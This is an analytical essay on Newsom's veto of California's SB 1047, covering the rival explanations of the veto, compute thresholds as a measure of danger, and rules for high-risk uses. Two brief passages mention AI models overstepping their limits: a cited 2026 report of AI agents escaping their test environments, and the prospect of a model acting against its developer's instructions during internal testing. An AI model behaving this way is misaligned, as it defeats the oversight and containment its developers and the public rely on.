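| California would lose its lead in AI | Google, OpenAI | Stated as a worry | One passing remark about curtailing innovation |
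| The federal government should handle this | OpenAI, Lofgren and Eshoo | Not in the reported remarks | Rejected |
| The law should target misuse, not development | NetChoice | Not in the reported remarks | Present, as a complaint about high-risk uses |
| The evidence is too thin | Lofgren and Eshoo | Not in the reported remarks | Present |

Newsom's office had therefore known of two of the veto message's objections since August. He could have borrowed them as a pretext, but he did not invent them at the last minute. OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and the members of Congress all wanted the matter left to the federal government, but he rejected that part of their case.

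Newsom's objection about small models is the hardest to trace to his earlier remarks. He may have raised it at Dreamforce, since journalists reported only parts of what he said there, but the published quotations show him worrying about burdening open-source developers, not about leaving dangerous small models unregulated. Zvi Mowshowitz accused Newsom of reversing his earlier concern, first fearing for the "little guy" and then faulting the bill for exempting the little guy.

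The two views are compatible. Open-source developers often build on large models, so a law could discourage their work by making Meta more cautious and still miss a small model that someone had trained to do harm. But addressing the two complaints would have required opposite changes. To protect open source, Wiener would have had to lighten the duties on large models that companies give away, whereas the objection about small models suggested covering more of them. If he had heard only the Dreamforce complaint and amended the bill to meet it, he would not have addressed the one in the veto message.

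### Whether his office asked for changes

Wiener says he heard neither complaint from the governor in time. He told KQED that Newsom's office did not engage with his office while the bill was going through the legislature. During those months, Wiener met with Andreessen Horowitz, the large technology companies and several Stanford professors who opposed the bill, and he changed it in response to some of the criticism.

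Wiener was also trying to satisfy Newsom, apparently by guesswork. At the end of August, he told KQED that he had made the latest amendments largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor, given the state's budget deficit. The amendments dropped the proposed new state division, among other changes, but kept the size threshold, which Newsom criticized first in his veto message. Nothing Newsom had said in public by then would have shown Wiener that the threshold was a problem. Wiener said at the time that Newsom "gives bills a fair shake" and that he was confident the governor would do the same for this one.

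Wiener's claim that the governor's office never proposed amendments to SB 1047 is one side's account, given just after he lost, but it is probably right. That same weekend, on 28 September, Newsom vetoed a Teamsters-backed bill to require a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, and he wrote in his veto message that he had offered several amendments that were not taken up. If he had also offered amendments to SB 1047, he had every reason to say so, because it would have answered the obvious complaint that he had waited too long. He wrote nothing like that in the SB 1047 message. By the time Newsom voiced his worries at Dreamforce, the legislature had gone home and nobody could have rewritten the bill to meet them.

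## What are the rival explanations of the veto, and what does each predict?

Newsom's silence while the legislature could still amend SB 1047 made many people doubt his veto message, but they doubted different things. One can ask whether his reasons were correct, whether he believed them, and whether they were decisive, meaning that he would have decided differently without them. These are separate questions, because a governor may give a sound reason he does not believe, believe a mistaken one, or sincerely hold a reason but would have vetoed the bill without it.

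The stock market's reaction is evidence only about whether Newsom's reasons were correct, not whether he believed them. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq, according to Astral Codex Ten. The day before, prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law. If investors had expected the bill to hurt these companies, the veto should have lifted their shares by about a third of the loss expected if it became law. So investors probably did not fear the bill much, though ordinary daily trading could hide a small effect.

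A reason was decisive if Newsom would have signed the bill without it. Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether a lower size threshold, or none, would have made Newsom more likely to sign, and answers "of course not". He is probably right, but this shows only that the objection about small models was not decisive. Newsom could still have believed it, and his objections about risky uses and thin evidence are separate. Newsom may also have had two reasons that were each enough for a veto, in which case neither was decisive because he would still have vetoed the bill if either one were removed.

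### Policy judgment

The policy-judgment explanation is that Newsom vetoed the bill because he believed his stated objections. This is most plausible if his main objections were about how AI is used and how much evidence was available. In that case, he would have thought that the law should regulate AI in the settings where it does harm, that nobody yet knew enough to write rules for developers, and that a better bill could reach him within a year or two. A commenter in *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* similarly argued that "too weak" was not Newsom's actual reason.

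One of Astral Codex Ten's sources offered a similar interpretation, in which a law firm that adapts an OpenAI model for paralegal work should carry most of the responsibility for safety. Astral Codex Ten replied that this does not help against bioterrorism, because terrorists who adapt a model will not obey California's rules. This is a good objection to the policy but a weaker reason to think that Newsom was insincere, since politicians often believe in flawed policies.

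Hardly anyone fully defended this reading. Mowshowitz looked for someone who thought the letter was genuine and found only Dean Ball, who vouched for its promise of further regulation. A few days later, on *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), Ball called the letter "very confusing" and contradictory, though he agreed with Newsom that the right thresholds for frontier models are hard to identify. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly welcomed Newsom's interest in finding the right rules. Mowshowitz put Clark's response down to diplomacy.

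### Industry pressure

Many more people attributed the veto to industry pressure. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) called it the result of a pressure campaign, and Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* made the same charge. Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, blamed the industry's "enduring power and influence" in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Kelsey Piper wrote that Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists".

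The most detailed version is about who had access to Newsom. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. It also names Ron Conway, an investor close to Newsom who owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral and reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Conway had helped organize the technology industry against the 2021 recall, and Astral Codex Ten puts him first among the people Newsom plausibly owed favors. The blog's author admits not fully understanding why Conway cared so much about this bill.

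Newsom's backers could have influenced the veto without a bribe or even a conversation about favors, because a governor who has relied on the same backers for years knows what they want and may look for a respectable reason to give it to them. But Newsom did not always give them what they wanted. In 2022 he signed a bill on children's online privacy, and when NetChoice sued to block it, he complained angrily to technology executives, according to the Los Angeles Times.

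Lobbying can also work by persuasion. If lobbyists convinced Newsom that SB 1047 would do harm, he acted on his own judgment, even if they misinformed him. Industry pressure is a separate explanation only if he did what the companies wanted whether or not he thought they were right. Records of meetings and donations don't distinguish the two cases, because they would be the same in both.

### Political calculation

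The political-calculation explanation is that Newsom chose what best served his standing and future campaigns. Transformer combines this with industry pressure, arguing that Newsom had presidential ambitions and found it too politically damaging to alienate Silicon Valley's power brokers. Alan Rozenshtein, the podcast's host, raised Newsom's national ambitions as a possible motive but said he had "no idea" whether they mattered.

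The bill was popular in polls, which is an obvious difficulty for this explanation. The best answer is that every investor who had fought the bill would remember if Newsom signed it, but few voters would remember if he vetoed it. Ball suspected that Newsom had timed the veto for a San Francisco 49ers football game, when the public was paying least attention. The timing is weak evidence, because the deadline was the next day and Newsom had little choice about when to act.

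A second difficulty is that Kamala Harris was then the Democratic nominee for president, so a Newsom campaign looked far off. Thad Kousser, a political scientist interviewed by KQED, thought a politician like Newsom would still ask how people would judge him in "5 or 10 years". But that could have been a reason to sign, since Transformer cites polling in which voters said they would hold Newsom personally responsible for a future AI catastrophe.

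His incentives were no simpler in 2026, when he was preparing to run for president (Miller, 2026, *Does Gavin Newsom have any regrets?*). Piedmont Exedra's *'Be on the right side of history'* quotes labor leader Lorena Gonzalez warning that union members would have little motivation to canvass for a candidate who ignored AI's threat to their jobs. It also notes how much the state budget had come to depend on tax revenue from AI. With pressures on both sides, almost any decision can look politically shrewd afterwards. This explanation can predict decisions only if it is tied to something measurable in advance, such as polls or how much voters say they care about AI.

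### A worry about innovation

On a mixed reading that draws on each of these, Newsom vetoed the bill because he sincerely feared it would damage California's AI industry, but he mentioned this fear only in passing in his letter because other objections sounded better. Mowshowitz puts concern for industry and innovation first on his list of likely explanations, ahead of lobbying and ambition.

This fits what Newsom said at Dreamforce and much of what he had said before. The Los Angeles Times traces his interest in government partly to his irritation at a city rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. In 2013 he published *Citizenville*, which criticizes governments for adopting technology too slowly. Gonzalez said of him, "His favorite word is 'innovation.'" Traders also took the worry seriously, and the bill's chances on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46 to 20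 percent on the day of his Dreamforce remarks.

Kousser suggested that such a worry could decide the matter even if Newsom and his staff had little technical understanding. Many people in the industry were calling the bill dangerous, and Newsom and his staff, unable to check their claims, may have thought a veto safer. Newsom's later remarks also fit this explanation. In Axios' *Newsom on AI "doomers," Trump and being called "slick"* (2026), he said he was not a "doomer" but did believe in guardrails.

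It is harder to explain why Newsom would have played the worry down. Michael Cohen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded that Newsom thought his real reasons would not reflect well on him. Yet when Newsom vetoed the driverless-truck bill that same weekend, he spoke openly of balancing worker protection with California's lead in technology. Mentioning innovation may have been more awkward with a bill about mass casualties, but that is a guess. On the 2024 evidence alone, this reading still seems the most likely, because Newsom had volunteered the worry in public before he decided on the bill.

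### Five later choices

The readings lead to different expectations about what Newsom would do next.

| Later choice | Policy judgment | Industry pressure | Political calculation | Worry about innovation | Do the readings differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a law with the same size threshold | Unlikely without new evidence | Likely if large developers accept it | Likely if it wins him credit | Likely if the duties are light | Yes |
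| Backing rules for high-risk uses | Likely | Unlikely if the industry objects | Likely where voters care | Likely only for light rules | Yes |
| Acting once the experts reported | Likely | Likely if the law is mild | Likely | Likely if the law is mild | No, for a mild law |
| Signing what large developers oppose | Likely if it meets his objections | Unlikely | Likely if it is popular enough | Unlikely if he expects a high cost | Yes |
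| Changing course | When evidence changes | When the companies' wishes change | When opinion changes | When danger outweighs the cost | Only if these change separately |

The size threshold looks like the clearest test of these explanations. If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because size is the wrong measure, he should have rejected the same measure in a later bill. But he had also asked for expert advice, and experts who defended thresholds would have given him an honest reason to change his mind. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold. The law was weaker by then, after industry lobbying, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

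His response to rules for high-risk uses is a more direct test of his stated preference. Such rules also tend to affect many more businesses than rules for a few developers, so a governor who mainly worried about harming innovation might like them even less than SB 1047. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots' Child Safety* (2025) mentions his 2025 veto of a bill to keep minors away from harmful chatbots. That veto counts against the policy-judgment reading, though how much depends on his reasons for it.

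Whether Newsom acted on the experts' report is the weakest test of the three explanations, because he could have done so under any of them. On the day of the veto, the Governor of California (2024) promised to work "thoughtfully — and swiftly" toward a solution. If he was sincere, he would have acted once he had the report, and if he was calculating, he would have wanted to keep a public promise. If he was serving the industry, he could have signed a mild law and called the matter closed. Only a law that followed advice the companies disliked would have distinguished the explanations.

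Which developers object, and for how long, matters for the fourth choice. The large companies split over SB 1047, and companies often oppose a draft but accept the amended version. A good test would be a bill that nearly all the large companies still opposed when Newsom signed it.

The last choice is informative only if evidence, public opinion and the industry's wishes change at different times. When Newsom revived parts of SB 1047 in September 2026, all three had changed together. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes AI agents escaping their test environments, growing public alarm, and industry leaders endorsing a slowdown.

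Nobody published this set of predictions in 2024. Anyone who derives them now knows what Newsom did afterward and could unintentionally adjust the explanation they favor to fit it.

### How one act should shift belief

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a later act can count as evidence. Suppose an observer in late 2024 considers only policy judgment and industry pressure, and gives each a 50 percent chance. She thinks Newsom would have a 20 percent chance of signing a law with the same size threshold if he had meant what his letter said, and a 60 percent chance if he had yielded to the industry. If he then signs one, her probability for industry pressure should rise to 75 percent.

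Imagine 100 such cases. In 50 of them Newsom meant his letter, and he signs in 10. In the other 50 he had yielded, and he signs in 30. Of the 40 cases in which he signs, 10 are cases of policy judgment, so her belief in that reading should fall from 50 to 25 percent. The general rule is:

odds after the act = odds before it × (chance of the act on one reading ÷ chance of the act on the other)

Here the odds start at 1 and become 1 × (20 ÷ 60), or one to three. Only the ratio of the two chances matters, so if she had thought the act 80 percent likely on both readings, her belief would not have changed. This is why a mild law after the experts' report is such weak evidence for either reading. If she had put the first chance at 40 percent instead of 20, to allow for the experts changing Newsom's mind, her belief in policy judgment would have fallen only to 40 percent.

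Suppose Newsom later signs a law that the large developers fought to the end. She had thought this 50 percent likely if policy judgment explained the veto and 10 percent likely if industry pressure did. The odds in favor of policy judgment therefore rise from 1:3 to 5:3, and her belief in it rises from 25 percent to about 63 percent.

Her calculation leaves out the other explanations. If Newsom was worried about innovation, he might also sign a light law with a size threshold, so some of the probability taken from the policy-judgment explanation should go to concern about innovation instead of industry pressure.

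### What people forecast in autumn 2024

Some commentators predicted what would happen to a broader bill. Piper predicted that Newsom would veto it too. Mowshowitz also thought a broader bill was more likely to be vetoed, and Transformer gave broader legislation "even less chance of passing". These forecasts bear directly on whether Newsom believed his complaint about small models. SB 53 did not test them, because it was a weaker bill.

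Other forecasts were about whether California would try again and whether other states would copy the bill. *SB 1047 gets vetoed*, a forum post, warned that there might not be another attempt and that other states would not copy it. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that advises lawmakers, told KQED that other states might copy the bill or do something similar in their next sessions. Her forecast was closer, since New York was working on its own AI safety law by the time Newsom signed SB 53. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that there would "without a doubt" be another chapter, and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *After Gov. Newsom's Veto, Is an AI Law in California Still Possible?*, thought a revised bill could well become law.

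Astral Codex Ten expected a policy victory in 2025 or soon after, but saw no sign that Newsom planned a stricter bill covering small models. It mocked the new expert group as a search that nobody meant to finish, though the group did finish its work. These forecasts were mostly about whether a law would follow, and every explanation of the veto is compatible with a law of some kind.

Mowshowitz made the most specific forecast about Newsom himself, in a list of ways the governor might change course. Rising public concern or AI incidents could change his political incentives, the people influencing him could change their minds, he could come to understand the issue better, or he might really want a comprehensive bill and work for one in good faith. The first possibility matched the circumstances of September 2026, two years later. But Mowshowitz gave no probabilities, and his list covered nearly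 every explanation of the veto, so a change of course by Newsom would have matched some item whatever his motives had been.

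## Are training compute and cost poor measures of a model's danger?

Newsom's first objection was that SB 1047 selected models by the amount and cost of the computing used to train them, instead of by the risks they pose. That objection could be right even if he vetoed the bill for a bad reason. Two papers, both public before the veto, contain most of the arguments about it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter for finding risky models. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

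### The case for counting operations

The case for using compute to measure danger starts with scaling laws, which describe how models trained with more compute usually get better at predicting text. Models that predict better tend to be more capable in general, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it acts on its own. Each of these relationships holds only roughly. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and prefer it to the alternatives mainly for practical reasons.

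One reason to use compute is that SB 1047's first duties, such as protecting the model against theft, began before training, when nobody can know how the model will score on a test of bioweapons knowledge, for example. A developer can calculate the compute in advance from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to budget for the hardware.

Compute is also hard to hide from a regulator. A training run of 10^26 operations occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, and a cloud company can measure how much of its hardware a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or model design. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, so the public has to estimate training compute. But a law can require developers to disclose it.

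A compute threshold is harder to evade than a limit on test scores. A developer might adjust a model to score below the limit on a particular test without making it much less capable, but a smaller training run using the same methods produces a weaker model. Ten times the compute also costs about ten times as much, so a high threshold exempts start-ups and universities without lawmakers having to define a small business.

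Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only to choose which models get a closer look, and then to use tests of those models to decide which safeguards they need. SB 1047 mostly worked this way. Size determined who had to run tests, and the bill forbade a release only if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill therefore considered size and actual risk in turn, though Newsom's letter presents them as alternatives.

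SB 1047 lacked one feature that Heim and Koessler like in the European Union's AI Act. That law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", but lets the developer argue otherwise and, if successful, avoid the extra duties. Under SB 1047, the developer of a large but harmless model would still have had to undergo yearly audits. On this point, Newsom's complaint that the bill went too far has some merit.

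### What the two thresholds meant in practice

The compute for a language model can be estimated from two numbers. One is its parameters, another word for its weights. The other is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. So:

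training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released three months after the veto, is a useful test case. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so only those count. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

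This is about one thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a more detailed formula and gets a similar figure, 2.9 × 10^24. DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.6 million, also far below the bill's $100 million threshold. Yet the model was strong, and DeepSeek soon built a reasoning model, R1, on top of it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that R1 matched a score the best proprietary models had first reached only 130 days earlier.

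The same report's figures give an estimate of what it would cost to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's main training run performed 3.3 × 10^24 operations in 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which is about 1.23 × 10^18 useful operations per chip per hour, or 340 trillion per second. At that speed, reaching the threshold would take 81 million chip-hours, or about 37,500 chips running for 90 days. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the training would cost about $162 million.

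Heim and Koessler give a much lower estimate of $70 million for the same number of operations. They assume a price of $1.80 an hour for a similar chip, which they admit is optimistic, and their total implies that each chip works about twice as fast as DeepSeek's did. Reasonable estimates of the cost of 10^26 operations in 2024 therefore ranged from below to above $100 million. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both thresholds, and it was unclear which would be harder to reach.

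Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, if 10^26 operations cost $162 million at the end of 2024, the higher estimate, they would cost less than $100 million by around the middle of 2026. After that, the bill's $100 million threshold would determine which models it covered.

| Date | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute needed to exceed both thresholds |
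|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $162 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Early 2027 | $81 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Early 2029 | $41 million | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Spring 2031 | $20 million | 4.9 × 10^26 |

With a starting cost of $70 million, the dollar threshold would have determined coverage from the beginning. Chip prices may not fall this smoothly, and a shortage could raise them temporarily. But the trend is awkward for the bill's supporters, because the bill would have let developers use more operations before any duties applied, even as they learned to get more ability out of each one.

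### How much ability a given amount of compute buys

Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between compute and ability changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to work. She points out that Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. Better data and training methods explain much of this progress. She also notes that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

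Her comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they seem, because most of them count parameters, and a small model may still be long and expensive to train. By the formula above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes more compute than training one with 176 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens.

Later evidence supports her more directly. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute and an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight months apart, differ by roughly eight points on this index.

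| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Share of the bill's compute threshold | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 500% | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66% | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4% | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched xAI's Grok 4 within seven months, with about 1/86 of the compute. Epoch calls its estimate of Grok 4's compute speculative, but even if the estimate is ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 used only about a ninth as much. SB 1047 would have covered a model like Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5.

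GPT-5 is a more serious problem for the bill. It was OpenAI's flagship and one of the most capable models in the world when it came out, but if Epoch's estimate is right, it would have fallen below the compute threshold. This estimate is speculative too, and the true figure would only have to be about one and a half times as high to reach the threshold.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in method. Developers used to put about a hundred times more compute into the initial training on text than into the later stages that refine a model. From around September 2024, they learned to use the later stages to teach models to reason, which cut the initial training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. Epoch illustrates this with a model that would have cost about $202 million to train the old way and $22 million the new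 way. SB 1047 might have covered the $202 million model but would have exempted the $22 million one.

Epoch expected this to be temporary. Compute for the later stages was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and developers would then have to increase total compute again. GPT-5 shows that a single change in method can put a leading model under a threshold that legislators had set above every known model a year earlier, though this doesn't mean compute has stopped mattering.

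### Other ways under the threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute developers can save by using other methods. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A developer can also enlarge a model it has already trained instead of starting again, which saves 20 to 76 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that these estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

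Extra computation at the time of use can reduce the training compute needed even further. A model can reason longer about a question, or produce many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer usually makes up for about 100 times less in training. A developer might then match the ability of a model trained with 10^26 operations using one trained with 10^24. That would be too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but someone planning an attack may need only a few good answers. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the European, American and British compute rules place no duties on this kind of computation. SB 1047's thresholds didn't count it either.

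Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically under 1 percent of what the original training used, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). It usually does little for general ability, but it can greatly improve a narrow skill. The bill's rules on fine-tuning dealt with this fairly well for large models, but they applied only to copies of a covered model. If someone had fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to write computer viruses, neither DeepSeek nor that person would have had any duties under the bill.

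### How soon cheaper models catch up

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this and still argue that new dangers appear first in the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made this argument, saying that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is probably an exception. But distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so at least some cheap models follow expensive ones.

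Models whose weights anyone can download show that abilities spread quickly beyond the companies that first had them, though these models are not always small and developers often don't disclose their training compute. Epoch found in May 2026 that the best of these models were on average four months behind the best closed models. Raschka puts the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. The true delay is probably longer than 64 days, because he compares only released models and companies may have had stronger ones in private.

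The measured delay also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train toward public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure is probably a better guide to ability in real use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier in a year or less.

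A delay of several months gives the state some time to prepare. If SB 1047 had been in force, its required tests might have shown that a large model could help someone build a weapon. Officials could then have expected a freely downloadable model to do the same within about a year, and used that time to strengthen controls on dangerous materials or fix vulnerable software. The bill would have done much less to control the downloadable model.

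Hacking is the area where cheaper models have already come close to serious danger. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. In a test that Epoch published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to develop attacks on the flaws they repaired. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. However, Newsom warned in his letter about "specialized" models, and GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose one.

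That warning fits biology best. Heim and Koessler report that specialized tools, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, accounted for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. SB 1047 had no such lower threshold. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 operations in 2025, it found none in biology, so the bill would almost certainly have missed every biological tool that existed then.

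Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold for biology models made sense, because data quality matters more than compute for those models, and a low threshold would cover a great many developers. It is also unclear how dangerous biology models are. A program that predicts protein shapes mostly helps someone who already knows a lot of biology, while a general model can help a beginner through a whole project. As of December 2026, there is no well-known case of a small specialized model proving as dangerous as the largest general ones.

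Newsom's prediction was about half right. Less than a year and a half after his letter, cheaper models had become as capable as models the bill would have covered. But they were general-purpose models, and they matched the previous year's leading models, which newer ones had already surpassed.

### Whether a gap is a reason to have no rule

The veto left larger gaps than the bill would have, so this part of Newsom's case depends on the "false sense of security" he predicted. It supports a veto only if that complacency would have increased the danger from small models by more than the bill reduced the danger from large ones.

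A hypothetical example shows how much people would have to relax for the bill to do net harm. Suppose large models account for 75 percent of the total danger, and the bill would have removed a fifth of that, or 15 points. The danger from small models would then have to rise from 25 points to more than 40, an increase of over 60 percent. If small models account for half the danger, the bill removes only 10 points, and an increase of over 20 percent is enough. The argument is therefore stronger if small models account for more of the danger.

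It is also hard to say who would have relaxed. Ordinary Californians take few precautions against AI-assisted weapons, so they had little to stop doing. The most likely group is legislators, who might have considered the problem solved after a long fight over SB 1047 and moved on. Companies that had adjusted to the law might also have resisted any extension. In this version of the argument, a weak or partial law uses up the political will for a better one. That does happen, and it would be a respectable reason for a veto if a better bill was likely the next year and signing SB 1047 would have made that bill much less likely.

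There are good replies to the concern that regulating only the largest models would weaken the political will to regulate smaller ones. Losing a fight over a bill also uses up political will. Michael Cohen, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, suggested starting with rules for the biggest models and extending them later. SB 1047 would have made this easier by setting up a board and a yearly review of the compute threshold, and by producing test results for legislators to cite. Newsom also signed 18 narrower AI bills that month, apparently without worrying that laws on specific issues such as deepfakes would make people think AI was under control. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the compute threshold, so a year of waiting did not bring small models under the law.

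Pistillo and Villalobos quote a May 2024 draft of the bill that also covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That clause might have applied to GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. But no model of that size was known in 2024 to compare them with, and a start-up could not have been sure in advance whether its model would qualify. The final text dropped the clause, which made the bill clearer but left out models that performed as well with less compute, the gap Newsom later objected to.

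Hooker proposes a different fix, a threshold that would adjust automatically every year to cover a fixed top share of new models, based on an index of several performance measures. This would keep up with better training methods. But a model does not become safer when others overtake it, so this threshold could free developers of dangerous models from their duties just as those models became cheap. Developers also can't measure a model's performance before training it, so the index could not trigger precautions that have to begin before training.

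### The cost to small firms

Extending the bill to cheaper models would also extend it to smaller companies, which Newsom had said he was worried about discouraging. To cover DeepSeek-V3, legislators would have had to lower the thresholds to about 3 × 10^24 operations and $5 million. A company that had spent $5.6 million on training would then have needed the same yearly outside audit as one that had spent $500 million. Kelsey Piper, in the post that Mowshowitz reproduces, says that keeping barriers low for start-ups is a very good reason to treat the most expensive models differently.

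The number of companies covered would grow even if legislators left the compute threshold unchanged. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 81 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations and 165 with more than 10^25. SB 1047's dollar threshold would have limited the number covered by excluding models that were cheap to train. This would have protected small firms but left out some capable models, and legislators could not have covered those models without giving up some of that protection.

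They could have reduced the conflict by making the duties lighter for smaller developers. Heim and Koessler argue that a law should demand less when it relies on a cruder measure. A small developer might only have to run a standard test for dangerous abilities, and take on the remaining duties if its model failed. That would come closer to judging "the system's actual risks", as Newsom wanted, at a cost a start-up could afford. California would still have had trouble enforcing any threshold against the Chinese companies that made the two cheapest models in the table above.

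## Would rules for high-risk uses have protected the public better, and did Newsom back them?

A lower size threshold would have covered smaller models, but it would not have addressed Newsom's other complaint, that SB 1047 ignored where people use AI and for what. Use-based rules require whoever deploys AI in a high-risk setting to take steps such as testing the system there, telling the people it affects, and making sure a person can overrule it. Colorado passed a law of this type in 2024. The law firm Foley (2024) contrasted it with SB 1047 because Colorado's law regulates AI by business sector or application.

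Suppose a utility uses a small model to help run a power grid, and a shop uses a very large one to answer customers' questions. SB 1047 would have put duties only on the large model's developer. Under a use-based law, the utility would have to test its model on its own network and keep engineers ready to override it, however little compute went into training it. The shop might only have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. If the danger is a blackout caused by the small model misjudging demand, the use-based law is better, because SB 1047 did not address that danger.

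### The case for regulating uses

Most harm from AI depends on where it is used. A mistake about shoe sizes leads to a return, but a mistake in a utility's control room can cut off service to a hospital. The utility knows its network and decides whether to use the model, while the model's developer may not know that the utility is a customer. A duty on the utility therefore falls on the party that creates the risk and can do the most to reduce it.

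The journalist Timothy Lee argues for regulating "systems, not models" in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill*. He imagines policymakers in 1984 worrying about harmful uses of computer chips, including by terrorists. A chip does the same arithmetic in a missile as in a cash register, and its maker can't know how it will be used. Lee argues that making chip companies responsible for every later use would have burdened the whole computer industry while stopping few terrorists.

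The analogy is good for ordinary software but weaker for the models Wiener had in mind. Unlike a chip, a trained model might contain knowledge of how to make a weapon, and its developer can test for that before anyone else has access. The developer can also train the model to refuse to share it, which has no real equivalent in a chip.

Lee also shared Meta's worry that SB 1047 would discourage the release of open-weight models. A use-based law would avoid this problem by holding whoever used a modified model responsible, rather than Meta.

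### What rules about uses cannot reach

Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a sufficiently capable general model has no fixed use. People can quickly turn it to almost anything, and the state has little control over what they choose. In the example above, someone could ask the shop's model, or another copy of it, for help breaking into the utility's control system. The use-based law covers the AI the utility runs, but the attacker would ignore the law. Criminal law already forbids the attack, so a further rule against using AI for it adds very little.

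Open weights make the problem worse. A company that offers a model only through its own website can watch for abuse and cut users off. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and neither the company nor California can recall it. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later, it is too late for testing to help.

Some dangers also arise before a model is deployed. Thieves might steal the weights from the developer's servers, or the model might act against its developer's instructions during internal testing. For this reason, SB 1047's duties began before training. A law that applied only when someone used AI in a setting such as a hospital or a bank would not cover these dangers.

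Mowshowitz's objection can be partly answered for biological weapons, because an attacker who ignores the law may still need something from a company that obeys it, such as made-to-order DNA. In September 2026 Newsom signed AB 1864, which, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out. Lofgren and Eshoo had recommended controls on physical tools in 2024. Such a law works whichever model the attacker used, including a small one. But it can't help against a cyberattack, which requires only a computer, and a determined buyer may find a supplier that California doesn't regulate.

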